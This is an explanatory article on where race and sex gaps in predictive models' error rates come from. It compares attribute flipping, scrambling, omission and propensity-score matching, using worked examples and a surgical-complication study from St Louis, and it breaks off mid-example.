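# Where Race and Sex Gaps in Model Errors Come From: Scrambling or Omitting the Attribute Versus Matched Evaluation

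## What an error gap is and the three places it can come from

Predictive models estimate how likely a person is to have a disease, default on a loan or commit another offense, and hospitals, banks and courts act on the estimates. Researchers often find that a model makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, for one race or sex than for another. This difference is an error gap. To find out where error gaps come from, some studies alter or hide the record of each person's race or sex and see how the errors change. Others compare only people whose records are otherwise similar.

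In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt other researchers' published classifiers for the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public set of 583 patient records with blood markers, sex and a diagnosis. They trained each classifier on men and women together, tested it on unseen records, and repeated this 100 times. With logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, the share of sick patients classified as healthy was 24 percentage points higher among women than among men. The dataset includes only 92 women with the disease, so the figure is rough, but all four kinds of classifier they tried missed a larger share of sick women than of sick men.

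The gap could have come from three places. First, the model may have learned to score women lower, because it had each patient's sex as an input and a smaller share of the women in this dataset were sick (65%, against 73% of the men). Second, the cause may be an unobserved trait, which is something that affects the outcome, differs between the groups and is not in the data. Straw and Wu cite earlier work suggesting that liver injury shows up more mildly in women's blood markers. If so, the same reading means something different in a woman, and the dataset doesn't record the reason. Third, the women may have had different recorded values, with more of them in the range where the model also misses men.

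Let A be the sensitive attribute (recorded race or sex), X the observed covariates (all the other recorded features) and Y the outcome. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways groups can differ. Under covariate shift, the groups have different distributions of X, but people with the same X have the same risk whatever their group, so $P(Y \mid X, A) = P(Y \mid X)$. Under outcome shift, the risk at a given X depends on the group, because some unobserved cause of Y is more common in one group. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat A as a direct cause of X or Y, which lets them leave aside whether race can be a cause at all.

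The model's use of the attribute is a slightly odd item on this list because it often occurs together with an unobserved trait. If X and A together predict Y better than X does alone, a group-aware model (one that receives A as an input) will put weight on A, and that weight stands in for the unrecorded traits. A group-blind model, which does not receive A, has to do without A or infer it from X.

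Two other things that can cause a gap don't fit neatly under these headings. First, the recorded outcome may be wrong more often in one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offense, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate one group's risk. Second, a model may fit a small group badly because it has too few examples.

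### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have a disease. The only recorded covariate is a blood test. Of the 300 patients who test positive, 165 have the disease, as do 35 of the 700 who test negative. A model that has learned these proportions assigns a risk of 55% to patients who test positive and 5% to those who test negative. The hospital flags every patient with a risk above 30%, so it flags everyone who tests positive.

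| | Sick | Not sick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the usual error rates are fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the line.

| Measure | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | flagged sick / all sick | 165/200 = 82.5% |
| False negative rate | unflagged sick / all sick | 35/200 = 17.5% |
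| False positive rate | flagged healthy / all healthy | 135/800 = 16.9% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged sick / all flagged | 165/300 = 55% |
| False discovery rate | flagged healthy / all flagged | 135/300 = 45% |
| False omission rate | unflagged sick / all unflagged | 35/700 = 5% |

Sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to one, and so do the positive predictive value and the false discovery rate, so the gap in one measure of a pair equals the gap in the other with the sign reversed.

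Two more measures use the score itself. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the sick patient scores higher in 69% of such pairs and the two tie in 28%, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 if each tie counts as half. Calibration means that the scores match how often people are sick, so 55% of the people with a score of 55% are sick. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the word to compare groups, requiring that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their race or sex.

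An error gap is a difference between groups in any of these measures of performance. An output gap is a difference in the model's average prediction, whether or not the predictions are correct. In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) call error gaps "unfairness" and output gaps "bias". Either can occur without the other. If men do have more heart attacks than women, a good model predicts a higher average risk for men, and this output gap need not reflect a mistake. The opposite case, a large error gap with no output gap, is easier to miss.

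### One threshold, different spreads of risk

Suppose the hospital serves two more groups of 1,000 people each and applies the same 30% threshold to them. In the few-positives group, each test result carries the same risk as in the reference group, but only 100 people test positive. In the weak-test group, 300 people test positive and 200 are sick, as in the reference group. But an unmeasured trait makes the test worse at separating sick from healthy people in this group, so 110 of the 300 positives and 90 of the 700 negatives are sick. Assume that every score the model gives in the table below is the true risk, given the test result and the group.

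| | Reference | Few-positives | Weak-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People testing positive | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| True risk if positive | 55% | 55% | 37% |
| True risk if negative | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Average risk | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 17.5% | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 5% | 24% |
| False discovery rate | 45% | 45% | 63% |
| False omission rate | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

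The false negative rate is 27.5 points higher in each of the other two groups than in the reference group, even though the model is calibrated in all three groups and estimates each person's risk correctly. The weak-test group has no output gap with the reference group, since the average prediction is 20% in both.

The general reason takes one line of algebra. Write $p_a(r)$ for the distribution of true risk $r$ in group $a$, and $t$ for the threshold. A person at risk $r$ turns out sick with probability $r$, so the sensitivity in that group is

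$$\text{sensitivity}_a = \frac{\int_t^1 r\,p_a(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 r\,p_a(r)\,dr}$$

and the false positive rate is the same expression with $1-r$ in place of $r$ in front of $p_a(r)$. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the quality of the model. Once the threshold is set, the error rates follow from the spread of risk, and two groups with different spreads will in general have different error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel note the exception, a model that predicts every outcome perfectly, for which all risks are zero or one. Pfohl and colleagues reach the same conclusion through causal graphs: in none of the kinds of population they examine does optimal prediction guarantee equal performance.

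Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and they encountered it well before machine learning researchers did. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with loans. A bank can apply the same standard to all applicants and still find that minority and white borrowers repay at different rates, because each group's repayment rate averages over everyone the bank approved, including people far above the cut-off.

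With real data too, an error gap can shrink because the model got worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent reoffending to records from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. The model ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black and 0.75 for white defendants, yet at a 25% threshold the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the white rate when their AUROC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

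None of this makes a gap harmless. "True risk" here means risk given the recorded covariates, so its spread depends on which covariates someone chose to record. The model is correct for the weak-test group, but the blood test is poor, and a better one would find more of the group's sick members. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a worse example, in which a bank scores applicants only by neighborhood. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

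The liver models fit this pattern at least in part. With logistic regression, women had more misses than men, but their false alarm rate was 18 points lower and their AUROC was only 3 points lower. The few-positives group differs from the reference group in much the same way. But the same differences would appear if the model subtracted a few points from women's scores just because they were women. Error rates alone cannot distinguish these two causes, so researchers began to alter the inputs.

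### Changing, shuffling or removing the attribute

In a flip test, the analyst gives the trained model each person's record with the opposite value of A and compares its outputs or errors with the original ones. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, describe a version in which the analyst sets A to each value in turn for a set of representative records, real or synthetic, and averages the differences in output. They consider this an easy causal question, because nothing outside the model's inputs can affect its output. The analyst learns whether the model's output depends on A when the rest of the record is unchanged, but not why A was worth using, which is a question about the population.

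A scramble test randomly reassigns the values of A among the people in the test data before the model makes its predictions. The model still sees the same share of each group, but a person's label no longer carries information about that person. The test measures how much of the gap depends on the labels being attached to the right people. A scramble changes fewer labels than a flip because many people get their original value back. If one group makes up 20% of the data, about 68% of all people keep their original label, though only about 20% of the smaller group do. Papers use these names inconsistently. Tripathi and colleagues, for example, use "scrambling" to describe inverting the attribute, which is a flip.

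For an omission test, the analyst retrains the model without A and measures the gap again, to see whether it persists in a model that never had the attribute. The retrained model can adjust, and Pfohl and colleagues give the formula for where it ends up if it fits the data perfectly:

$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_a P(A = a \mid X)\; E[Y \mid X, A = a]$$

A group-blind model predicts an average of the two groups' risks, weighted by how likely a person with those covariates is to belong to each group. When the covariates nearly determine the group, one weight is close to one, and the model predicts almost what it would have predicted if it had been given A. An omission test then shows almost no change, even if group membership is strongly related to the outcome.

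The comparison also has to change only one thing. UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish young children, at first used race as one of five inputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how UTICalc's developers dropped race in 2022 and, in the same revision, added the child's history of these infections and the duration of the fever. Any difference between the two versions therefore mixes the effect of removing race with that of adding two inputs.

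Tripathi and colleagues argue that if scrambling or omitting the attribute removes the gap, that suggests the attribute was tagging unobserved characteristics. This is reasonable, but a gap that remains is only weak evidence against an unobserved trait. In the earlier comparison of the reference group with the weak-test group, the entire gap comes from an unobserved trait. Flipping the group labels lowers the prediction for a positive test in the reference group from 55% to 37% and raises the prediction for a negative test from 5% to 13%. Nobody's prediction crosses the 30% threshold, so no error changes. Retraining on the two groups pooled, without the labels, gives predictions of 46% for a positive test and 9% for a negative one, and again nobody crosses the threshold. The gap stays at 27.5 points in both tests.

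### Comparing people with similar records

Matched evaluation keeps the model unchanged and changes which people are compared. The analyst pairs each member of one group with a member of the other who has similar covariates, discards anyone without a match, and measures the error gap among the pairs. This tests whether the gap remains when the two groups have similar recorded characteristics.

With one blood test, pairing is trivial. With fifty covariates, hardly anyone has a double, and the standard way round this is the propensity score, the probability that a person belongs to a given group, computed from the observed covariates:

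$$e(x) = P(A = 1 \mid X = x)$$

*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) introduced the propensity score to compare patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, so A = 1 meant "treated". *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) replaced treatment with membership of a protected group, and matched evaluations by race or sex do the same.

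It is not obvious that matching on one number should balance fifty covariates. But Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that, among people with the same score, X and A are independent. Suppose A = 1 means female, and two very different kinds of patient both have a score of 0.3: 100 elderly smokers, of whom 30 are women, and 200 young diabetics, of whom 60 are women. Among the women with this score, one third are elderly smokers (30 of 90). Among the men, one third are as well (70 of 210). It has to come out that way, because a shared score of 0.3 means that every kind of patient contributes women and men in the same ratio of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule says the same for any score $s$ between zero and one:

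$$P(X = x \mid A = 1,\, e(X) = s) = \frac{s \cdot P(X = x \mid e(X) = s)}{s} = P(X = x \mid e(X) = s)$$

and the corresponding line for A = 0 has $1-s$ above and below. The balance holds on average and not pair by pair: an elderly smoker may well have a young diabetic for a partner. It also covers only the covariates that went into the score. A trait that nobody recorded can differ between the matched groups as much as it did before.

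Matching the invented patients in the few-positives group with those in the reference group means taking 100 people with a positive test and 700 with a negative test from each group. Sensitivity is then 61% in both groups, and the 27.5-point gap disappears because the groups differed only in their mix of test results. The weak-test group already has the same mix as the reference group, so matching does not reduce its gap.

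Weighted evaluation makes the same comparison without discarding people who have no match. Qureshi and colleagues, who were looking for discrimination in recorded decisions, gave each person outside the protected group a weight proportional to $e(x)/(1-e(x))$, so that the weighted group had the protected group's mix of covariates. They attributed any difference that remained after weighting to group membership or to covariates left out of the analysis, but the method cannot separate the two.

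A gap that vanishes after matching is easier to interpret, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, any group-blind model, however inaccurate, makes equal errors in both groups once X is balanced. If the model does badly on some kind of patient because the training data included few of them, and most of those patients are women, matching will attribute the gap to the covariates and hide the poor fit.

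Matching also depends on overlap, the range of covariate values where both groups are present. A patient having a gynecological operation has a propensity score near one and no male counterpart, so the matched gap excludes the model's errors on her. The analyst chooses how close two scores must be to count as a match, and such choices can change the result.

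## Surgical complications at a St Louis hospital, where all the tests were run on one set of models

Tripathi and colleagues, most of whom work in the anesthesiology department at Washington University in St Louis, ran a flip test, an omission test and a matched evaluation on the same set of models. The models predict surgical complications from information available before the operation. A preoperative clinic could use the predictions to warn patients, and clinicians who monitor operations remotely could use them to decide which patients to watch.

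The data cover 52,499 operations on adults with a breathing tube at Barnes-Jewish Hospital between June 2012 and August 2016. The records include medical history, recent laboratory results, vital signs, height and weight, smoking and drinking, and a clinician's grade of the patient's overall health. The models predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The team counted a case as kidney injury if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or by at least 50% within 48 hours.

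| | Operations | Died within 30 days | Acute kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26,206 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Men | 25,897 | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Black patients | 10,207 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| White patients | 39,838 | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| All | 52,499 | 3.5% | 6.3% |

Another 2,454 patients had a different race or no race on record, and 8.5% of them died. The team did not try to interpret this death rate, because a missing entry can mean an emergency patient who was unable to answer.

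They trained five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest (the average of 200 trees), gradient boosting (the sum of 200 one-split trees) and a neural network. To measure errors on unseen patients, they drew 150 bootstrap samples, each made by picking records at random with replacement until the sample was as large as the original data. Because some records repeat, each sample misses about 37% of them, so the team could train on the sample and test on the records it missed. They reported ranges instead of significance tests, reasoning that a large gap deserves attention even if its size is uncertain, and that a tiny gap may not deserve it even if its size is certain.

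### The gaps before any test

The models predicted more complications for men than for women, in line with the true rates, and their outputs differed less by race. The error gaps were less regular. Tripathi and colleagues show the sizes of these gaps mostly in bar charts, so the table gives only their direction.

| | Women compared with men | Black patients compared with white patients |
|---|---|---|
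| Acute kidney injury | Much higher false negative rate, lower false positive rate, similar false discovery rate, lower false omission rate | No meaningful differences |
| Death within 30 days | Similar false negative rate, much lower false positive rate, similar false discovery rate, slightly lower false omission rate | Higher false discovery rate; somewhat higher false positive rate in two of the five classifiers; otherwise similar |

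Part of this looks like the effect of a shared threshold. Because complications are rare, the team weighted a missed death 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, and a missed kidney injury 14 times as heavily. A model that applies those weights exactly flags a patient whose risk of death $p$ satisfies $25p > 1 - p$, which means a risk above 1/26, or 3.8%. For kidney injury the cut-off is 1/15, or 6.7%. The men's average rates are above both cut-offs, and the women's are below both. Even a good model will therefore tend to miss a larger share of the women who have complications and raise fewer false alarms about the women who don't, as in the few-positives group of the earlier example.

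Kidney injury fits that description well, including the similar false discovery rates. Deaths fit it only partly, because the models raised fewer false alarms about women but did not miss more of their deaths. Deaths may be easier to predict. The definition of kidney injury may also contribute to the difference between the two outcomes, since creatinine behaves differently in women and men.

### Flipping the attribute and retraining without it

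The team flipped patients' recorded sex and race, one at a time, and also retrained the models without each attribute. With either change, the gap in outputs by sex persisted and sometimes grew, and the gap by race hardly changed.

A gap can grow when the labels are flipped. Suppose the rest of the record puts women's average score 4 points below men's, and the label "female" adds 1 point, so the output gap is 3 points. After a flip, the men get the extra point and the women lose it, so the gap widens to 5. A wider gap after a flip therefore means that the model scores a woman higher than a man with the same record, and that the correct label had been narrowing the gap.

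A weight in that direction has a plausible medical explanation. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a woman with the same creatinine level as a man usually has weaker kidneys. *Sex bias in prediction and diagnosis of cardiac surgery associated acute kidney injury* (Demirjian, Huml and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 58,526 heart operations at the Cleveland Clinic. Women had 35% higher odds of kidney injury than men with the same creatinine level before surgery, but 10% lower odds than men with the same estimated kidney function.

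The error gaps also remained. Flipping sex did not change the gaps in false negative or false positive rates for either outcome. Retraining without the attribute made the false negative gaps very slightly smaller and the false positive gaps very slightly larger. Tripathi and colleagues concluded that "direct discrimination" did not fully explain the gaps. In a later study, *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022) again found that the gaps at this hospital remained after they dropped the attribute.

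### The impossible patients a flip creates

Flipping an attribute such as sex changes only that entry in a patient's record, so a woman who had a hysterectomy becomes a man who had one. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's prediction is an extrapolation.

Statisticians know this fault from permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 to measure how much a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles the feature among the records and measures how much accuracy falls. A scramble test shuffles the attribute in the same way and counts errors by group. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), later revised with Zhou, Hooker and Mentch point out that if pregnancy status is shuffled in data that also record sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

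One simulation used 200 records with two closely related features (a correlation of 0.9), only the first of which affected the outcome. Shuffling the second feature produced records with a high value of one feature and a low value of the other, which the training data hardly contained. For these records, each tree in a random forest predicted the average outcome of whichever group of real records its splits happened to reach. The predictions changed a lot, so the second feature looked important even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks were also unreliable, as 100 networks trained on such data disagreed widely wherever there were no records. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they apply the same slope everywhere.

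Impossible records tend to exaggerate a feature's importance, but the flips in St Louis changed almost nothing. Logistic regression, which applies one formula to every record, also agreed with the random forest. The null result is therefore probably not an artifact of impossible records.

Trees have another weakness that works in the opposite direction. Once a tree has separated off the gynecology patients, everyone in that branch is a woman, and the tree cannot split them further by sex. Flipping the sex label therefore cannot change their predictions, and the test finds no effect for these patients, however much their sex contributes to their risk.

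A model's developer could also exploit the artificial records to make an unfair model look fair. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, cite work by Slack and colleagues in which a model passed as fair because it treated real people unfairly but behaved differently on records that mixed several people's entries. Mase and colleagues propose a measure that compares only real people who are similar on chosen features. It can assign importance to race even if the model never received race, which they consider an advantage. This is a drawback for finding the source of an error gap, because the analyst can't distinguish the model's use of race from its use of features correlated with race.

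*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) also flips sex, but it compares each woman with a realistic man instead of an impossible one. It maps the women onto the men so that the total distance between counterparts is as small as possible, then looks for women whom the model classifies differently from their counterparts. This works even when the model was never given sex as an input. But every woman gets a counterpart, including the gynecology patient, and a difference in how the model classifies the two may come from their operations.

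Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model after dropping or shuffling the feature, or drawing the new value from its distribution given the rest of the record. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, have since developed restricted methods of the second kind. One predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the residuals; another moves each value a short distance. These suit numerical features better than an attribute with two values, which cannot move a short distance. For sex, drawing from the conditional distribution means labeling each patient female with a probability equal to the patient's propensity score. A patient with a score of 0.5 has their recorded sex changed half the time, and the gynecology patient almost never does. This removes the impossible patients, but it hardly tests anyone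 whose record already reveals their sex.

### Finding a man for every woman

Matched evaluation has the same problem. The team estimated propensity scores with logistic regression, then tried to pair each woman with a man, and each Black patient with a white patient, whose score differed by at most 0.05 (the caliper). Only 2.8% of Black patients had no match, compared with 69% of women.

Some of the women had operations that men rarely or never have, such as gynecological and breast surgery. Height was another cause. Tripathi and colleagues noticed that it strongly separated the sexes but kept it in the propensity model because it might matter for other calculations.

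A rough calculation shows how much height could do by itself. Among the heart patients whom Demirjian and colleagues studied, men's and women's heights differed by 1.99 standard deviations. If heights follow two bell curves that far apart, the groups are equally large and each man can be a partner only once, the share of women who can find a man of the same height is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1.99}{2}\right) \approx 0.32$$

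where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That leaves 68% of women unmatched before anyone looks at their operations. The closeness to the real figure is partly luck, since the heights come from another hospital and the St Louis scores also used many other features.

Matching patients by race was easier than matching them by sex because the data held about four white patients for every Black patient, so most Black patients had several possible matches. The numbers of women and men were nearly equal, so when a kind of record is more common among women, some of those women have no match.

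The team did remove one feature from the propensity model, ideal body weight. Clinicians calculate it from height and sex, often with the Devine formula, which *The quest for optimal ketamine dosing formula in treatment-resistant major depressive disorder* gives as

$$\text{ideal weight} = 0.9 \times (\text{height in cm} - 152) + \begin{cases} 50 \text{ kg} & \text{for men} \\ 45.5 \text{ kg} & \text{for women} \end{cases}$$

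A person 170 cm tall has an ideal weight of 66.2 kg if male and 61.7 kg if female, so anyone who knows a person's height and ideal weight can work out their sex. A propensity model with both features would give almost every woman a score near one and almost every man a score near zero, and no women could be matched with men.

General advice on propensity scores supports the removal. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* says the best propensity model is the one that balances the groups, not the one that best predicts group membership, so analysts should leave out variables that affect membership but not the outcome. By that standard, height is also a doubtful case.

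Ideal weight could also undermine the omission and flip tests for sex. Tripathi and colleagues report dropping it only from the propensity model. If the classifiers kept it, a logistic regression retrained without the sex column could still recover sex from height and ideal weight by subtraction, so it would lose almost no information. A flip would change the sex column but not ideal weight, which also encodes sex. Both tests would then show little change by sex, however much the model relied on it. The race tests do not have this problem.

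The caliper matters less, but it still affects which patients can be matched. *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies* gives the usual width as 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log-odds. If the St Louis caliper of 0.05 is a difference in probability, it allows a patient with a score of 0.02 to match one with a score of 0.07, although their odds differ almost fourfold. The same caliper is much stricter in terms of odds at scores near 0.5.

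### What matching did to the gaps

In the matched sample, the output gap by sex shrank greatly, and the gap by race disappeared or changed sign. Tripathi and colleagues infer that observed covariates explain some of the racial difference in outputs and that unobserved factors directly explain some too.

The second half of that inference is doubtful. A model computes its output only from X and A, so if matching really balances X, any remaining output gap must come from the weight the model puts on A. An unobserved trait can affect the output only through that weight, and flipping race had hardly changed the gap. Imperfect balance between the matched groups seems at least as likely a cause.

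Unlike a prediction, an error also depends on what happened to the patient, which an unobserved trait can affect directly. Matching changed the error gaps a great deal, especially those between men and women, but in no consistent direction, and some reversed. The team concluded that covariates explain only part of the disparity.

Matching can reverse a gap when the covariates and an unobserved trait affect it in opposite directions. In the reference group from the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 people test positive, the risk is 55% after a positive test and 5% after a negative one, and the model misses 17.5% of the sick. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 people test positive in a second group, but the test works better there, with risks of 70% and 3%. Then 70 of the positives and 27 of the negatives are sick, so the model misses 27.8% of the sick, 10 points more than in the reference group. If the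 groups are matched on the test result, with 100 positives and 700 negatives from each, the model misses 21 of 91 sick people in the second group (23%) and 35 of 90 in the reference group (39%). The gap is now 16 points in the second group's favor. In a case like this, the covariates account for more than the whole gap, so it would be wrong to say they explain part of it.

Chance could also explain this inconsistency. Each bootstrap sample leaves about 9,600 women for testing. If 31% of them are matched, that is about 3,000 women, of whom around 80 would have died at the average death rate. A false negative rate based on 80 deaths can easily be off by 5 percentage points, and repeating the procedure 150 times on the same hospital's records cannot remove that uncertainty.

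The matched women are also unusual. Their records look the most like men's, so they are probably taller than average and had operations that both sexes have.

### Checks on the training

Some error gaps come from the way a model learns. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the average error in each group into noise N, bias B and variance V. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded covariates. Bias is the systematic error of the kind of model in use, and variance is the error that comes from having trained on one sample of people and not another. The size of the error gap is then

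$$\left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

More training data can reduce variance, and a better kind of model can reduce bias, but reducing noise requires recording more about each person. So if the noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information or extra bias or variance.

Tripathi and colleagues made three checks related to variance and bias. They reduced the number of white patients to match the number of Black patients, in case the larger group had dominated the training. They also trained a separate model for each group, so that patterns learned from one could not carry over to the other. They then compared simple and flexible classifiers, because they expected carry-over to harm simple classifiers more and a shortage of data from one group to harm flexible ones more.

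Reducing the number of white patients did not close the gaps and made several of them worse. The models missed fewer of the Black patients who had complications and more of the white ones. Logistic regression varied most, although the team had expected the flexible models to be more sensitive. This check cannot add Black patients, so it can show whether the white patients' greater numbers skewed the models, but not whether 10,207 Black patients were enough. Only about 280 of those Black patients died, and with the reduced white group the models had at most about 620 deaths to learn from.

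Separate training narrowed the disparities somewhat, so carry-over probably explains a little of them. The random forest and logistic regression did not differ consistently. Registry data on a related problem show no simple ranking of model types either. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, reviews a study by Lucas and colleagues of readmission after bowel cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. A neural network had the smallest racial disparities, while logistic regression and two flexible tree-based methods had larger ones.

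### Comparing patients with the same health grade

The team also compared patients within grades of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale, which rates how sick patients are before surgery. The grade was among the most important predictors in their models. They merged the grades into three groups: healthy patients, patients with systemic disease, and patients whose disease constantly threatens their lives. They then split each group into emergencies and planned operations.

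Almost none of the healthy patients had complications, so their error rates are not very informative. Among patients with systemic disease, every classifier missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among white patients. The overall figures showed no racial difference in missed deaths.

Both findings can be true because each group's overall miss rate weights each grade by its share of that group's deaths. Suppose a model misses 10% of deaths in the gravest grades for both races, but in the middle grades it misses 50% of Black patients' deaths and 34% of white patients' deaths. If 70% of Black patients' deaths and 50% of white patients' deaths are in the gravest grades, and the rest are in the middle grades, the model misses 22% of deaths in each group overall, which hides the gap in the middle grades.

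The grade depends on the clinician's judgment, however. *Mind the gap* compared the grades that surgeons and anesthesiologists gave to the same 684 patients. Surgeons put 69% of them in the two healthiest grades, while anesthesiologists put 47% there. The anesthesiologists agreed with an expert board 63% of the time and the surgeons 52%. If clinicians in St Louis graded Black and white patients by slightly different standards, then Black and white patients with the same grade were not equally ill, and the gap within a grade reflects the clinicians' errors as well as the model's.

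Tripathi and colleagues then asked which patients gain from the full model. They compared it with a basic model that used only age, sex, race and type of surgery, and measured how much more probability the full model gave to the actual outcome, with extra weight on complications. For deaths, patients aged 50 to 72 gained most, some chest surgery patients were worse off with the full model, and sex did not help predict who gained. For kidney injury, race helped considerably to predict who gained and sex helped less, although the error gaps had been large by sex and negligible by race. A group can have the same error rates as another and still gain less from the full model if the basic model already predicted its outcomes about as well.

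### When neither test removes the gap

Besides their rule about scrambling and omission, Tripathi and colleagues have a rule that if matching removes an error gap, differences in observed characteristics caused it.

When scrambling or omitting the attribute removes a gap, the model may simply have given the attribute too much weight, for instance because it was trained on a small group that happened to have an unusual number of deaths. Omitting the attribute would then remove the gap by correcting that mistake. The rule that treats a vanished gap as a sign of unobserved characteristics does not account for this simpler explanation. Testing the model on new patients can help separate the two cases, since including the attribute should improve predictions only if it stands for a real trait.

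The rule about matching holds only for patients who were matched. When 69% of women are left unmatched, a gap by sex can disappear because the model's worst errors were on those women.

In St Louis, neither test reliably removed the gaps by sex, a result the rules do not cover. An unobserved trait could still explain these gaps. The weak-test group in the earlier example showed the same pattern, and its whole gap came from a trait that nobody had recorded. Knowing someone's group lets a model raise or lower the scores of everyone in it, but does not help the model identify which of them are ill.

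The team's own explanations are of this type. They suggest that men's operations may vary more than the "surgery type" entry captures, and that social and economic circumstances, which the data barely cover, may vary more among men than among women. This hidden variation would make men's outcomes harder to predict, which could explain the extra false alarms for men but not easily the missed kidney injuries in women. The missed injuries fit better with another of the team's suggestions, that because medical research long concentrated on white men, the risk factors clinics record may be the ones that matter most for them.

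*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a method that could in principle divide the gap in error rates further, into a direct effect of the attribute on the prediction, an indirect effect through other features that the attribute influences, and a spurious part from causes shared by the attribute and the prediction. Flipping the attribute addresses only the direct effect, and matching cannot separate the other two. Separating them requires a causal model of how sex, health and surgery are related, which hospital records alone do not provide. Simulated populations avoid this problem because the people who build them know the source of the gap.

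The gap in kidney injury may also come partly from how the outcome is defined. The women in the Cleveland data had a median creatinine level of 0.86 mg/dL before surgery and the men 1.04, so a rise of 0.3 is a 35% increase for the typical woman and a 29% increase for the typical man. By Demirjian and colleagues' counts, 6.3% of men and 5.0% of women qualified as cases through the 0.3 rule alone. But among patients who started at 0.8 mg/dL, a woman whose creatinine rose by 0.2 just after surgery had the same risk of moderate or severe kidney injury as a man whose creatinine rose by 0.3. *Laboratory Diagnostic of Acute Kidney Injury and Its Progression*, a study of 7,592 cases in Leipzig, also found that having little muscle makes it harder to meet the criteria for kidney injury.

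The St Louis team used the same 0.3 rule. Their models may therefore have learned to predict a milder condition in men than in women, and it is unclear which sex's errors this would increase. Flipping, omission and matching all use the recorded outcome as the correct answer, so none of them could have revealed the problem. The models missed about the same share of deaths in women as in men, and deaths are recorded without a creatinine rule.

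## Simulated populations and US census data, where the source of the gap can be known

In a hypothetical example, group 0 and group 1 each have 1,000 people, and the only recorded covariate, X, is either 0 or 1. The model has learned the true proportions in its data and flags anyone with an estimated risk above 18%.

In population one, 10% of people with X = 0 and 60% of people with X = 1 are sick, in both groups. The groups differ only in the share of people with X = 1, which is 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1.

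| Population one | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (flagged) | 500 people, 300 sick | 200 people, 120 sick |
| X = 0 (not flagged) | 500 people, 50 sick | 800 people, 80 sick |
| False negative rate | 50/350 = 0.14 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 200/650 = 0.31 | 80/800 = 0.10 |

Omitting A changes nothing here, because A adds no information once the model has X. Matching on X keeps 200 pairs with X = 1 and 500 pairs with X = 0. Each matched group then has 170 sick people, and the model misses 50 of them, so the false negative rate is 0.29 in both groups and the gap closes.

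In population two, half of each group has X = 1. Group 0 has the same risks as before, 10% for X = 0 and 60% for X = 1, but an unobserved trait raises group 1's risks to 20% and 80%. A group-aware model flags everyone in group 1, since even the lower risk is above the 18% threshold. A group-blind model averages the two groups' risks to 15% for X = 0 and 70% for X = 1, so it flags only the people with X = 1.

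| Population two | Group 0, either model | Group 1, model with A | Group 1, model without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 500 people, 300 sick, flagged | 500 people, 400 sick, flagged | 500 people, 400 sick, flagged |
| X = 0 | 500 people, 50 sick, not flagged | 500 people, 100 sick, flagged | 500 people, 100 sick, not flagged |
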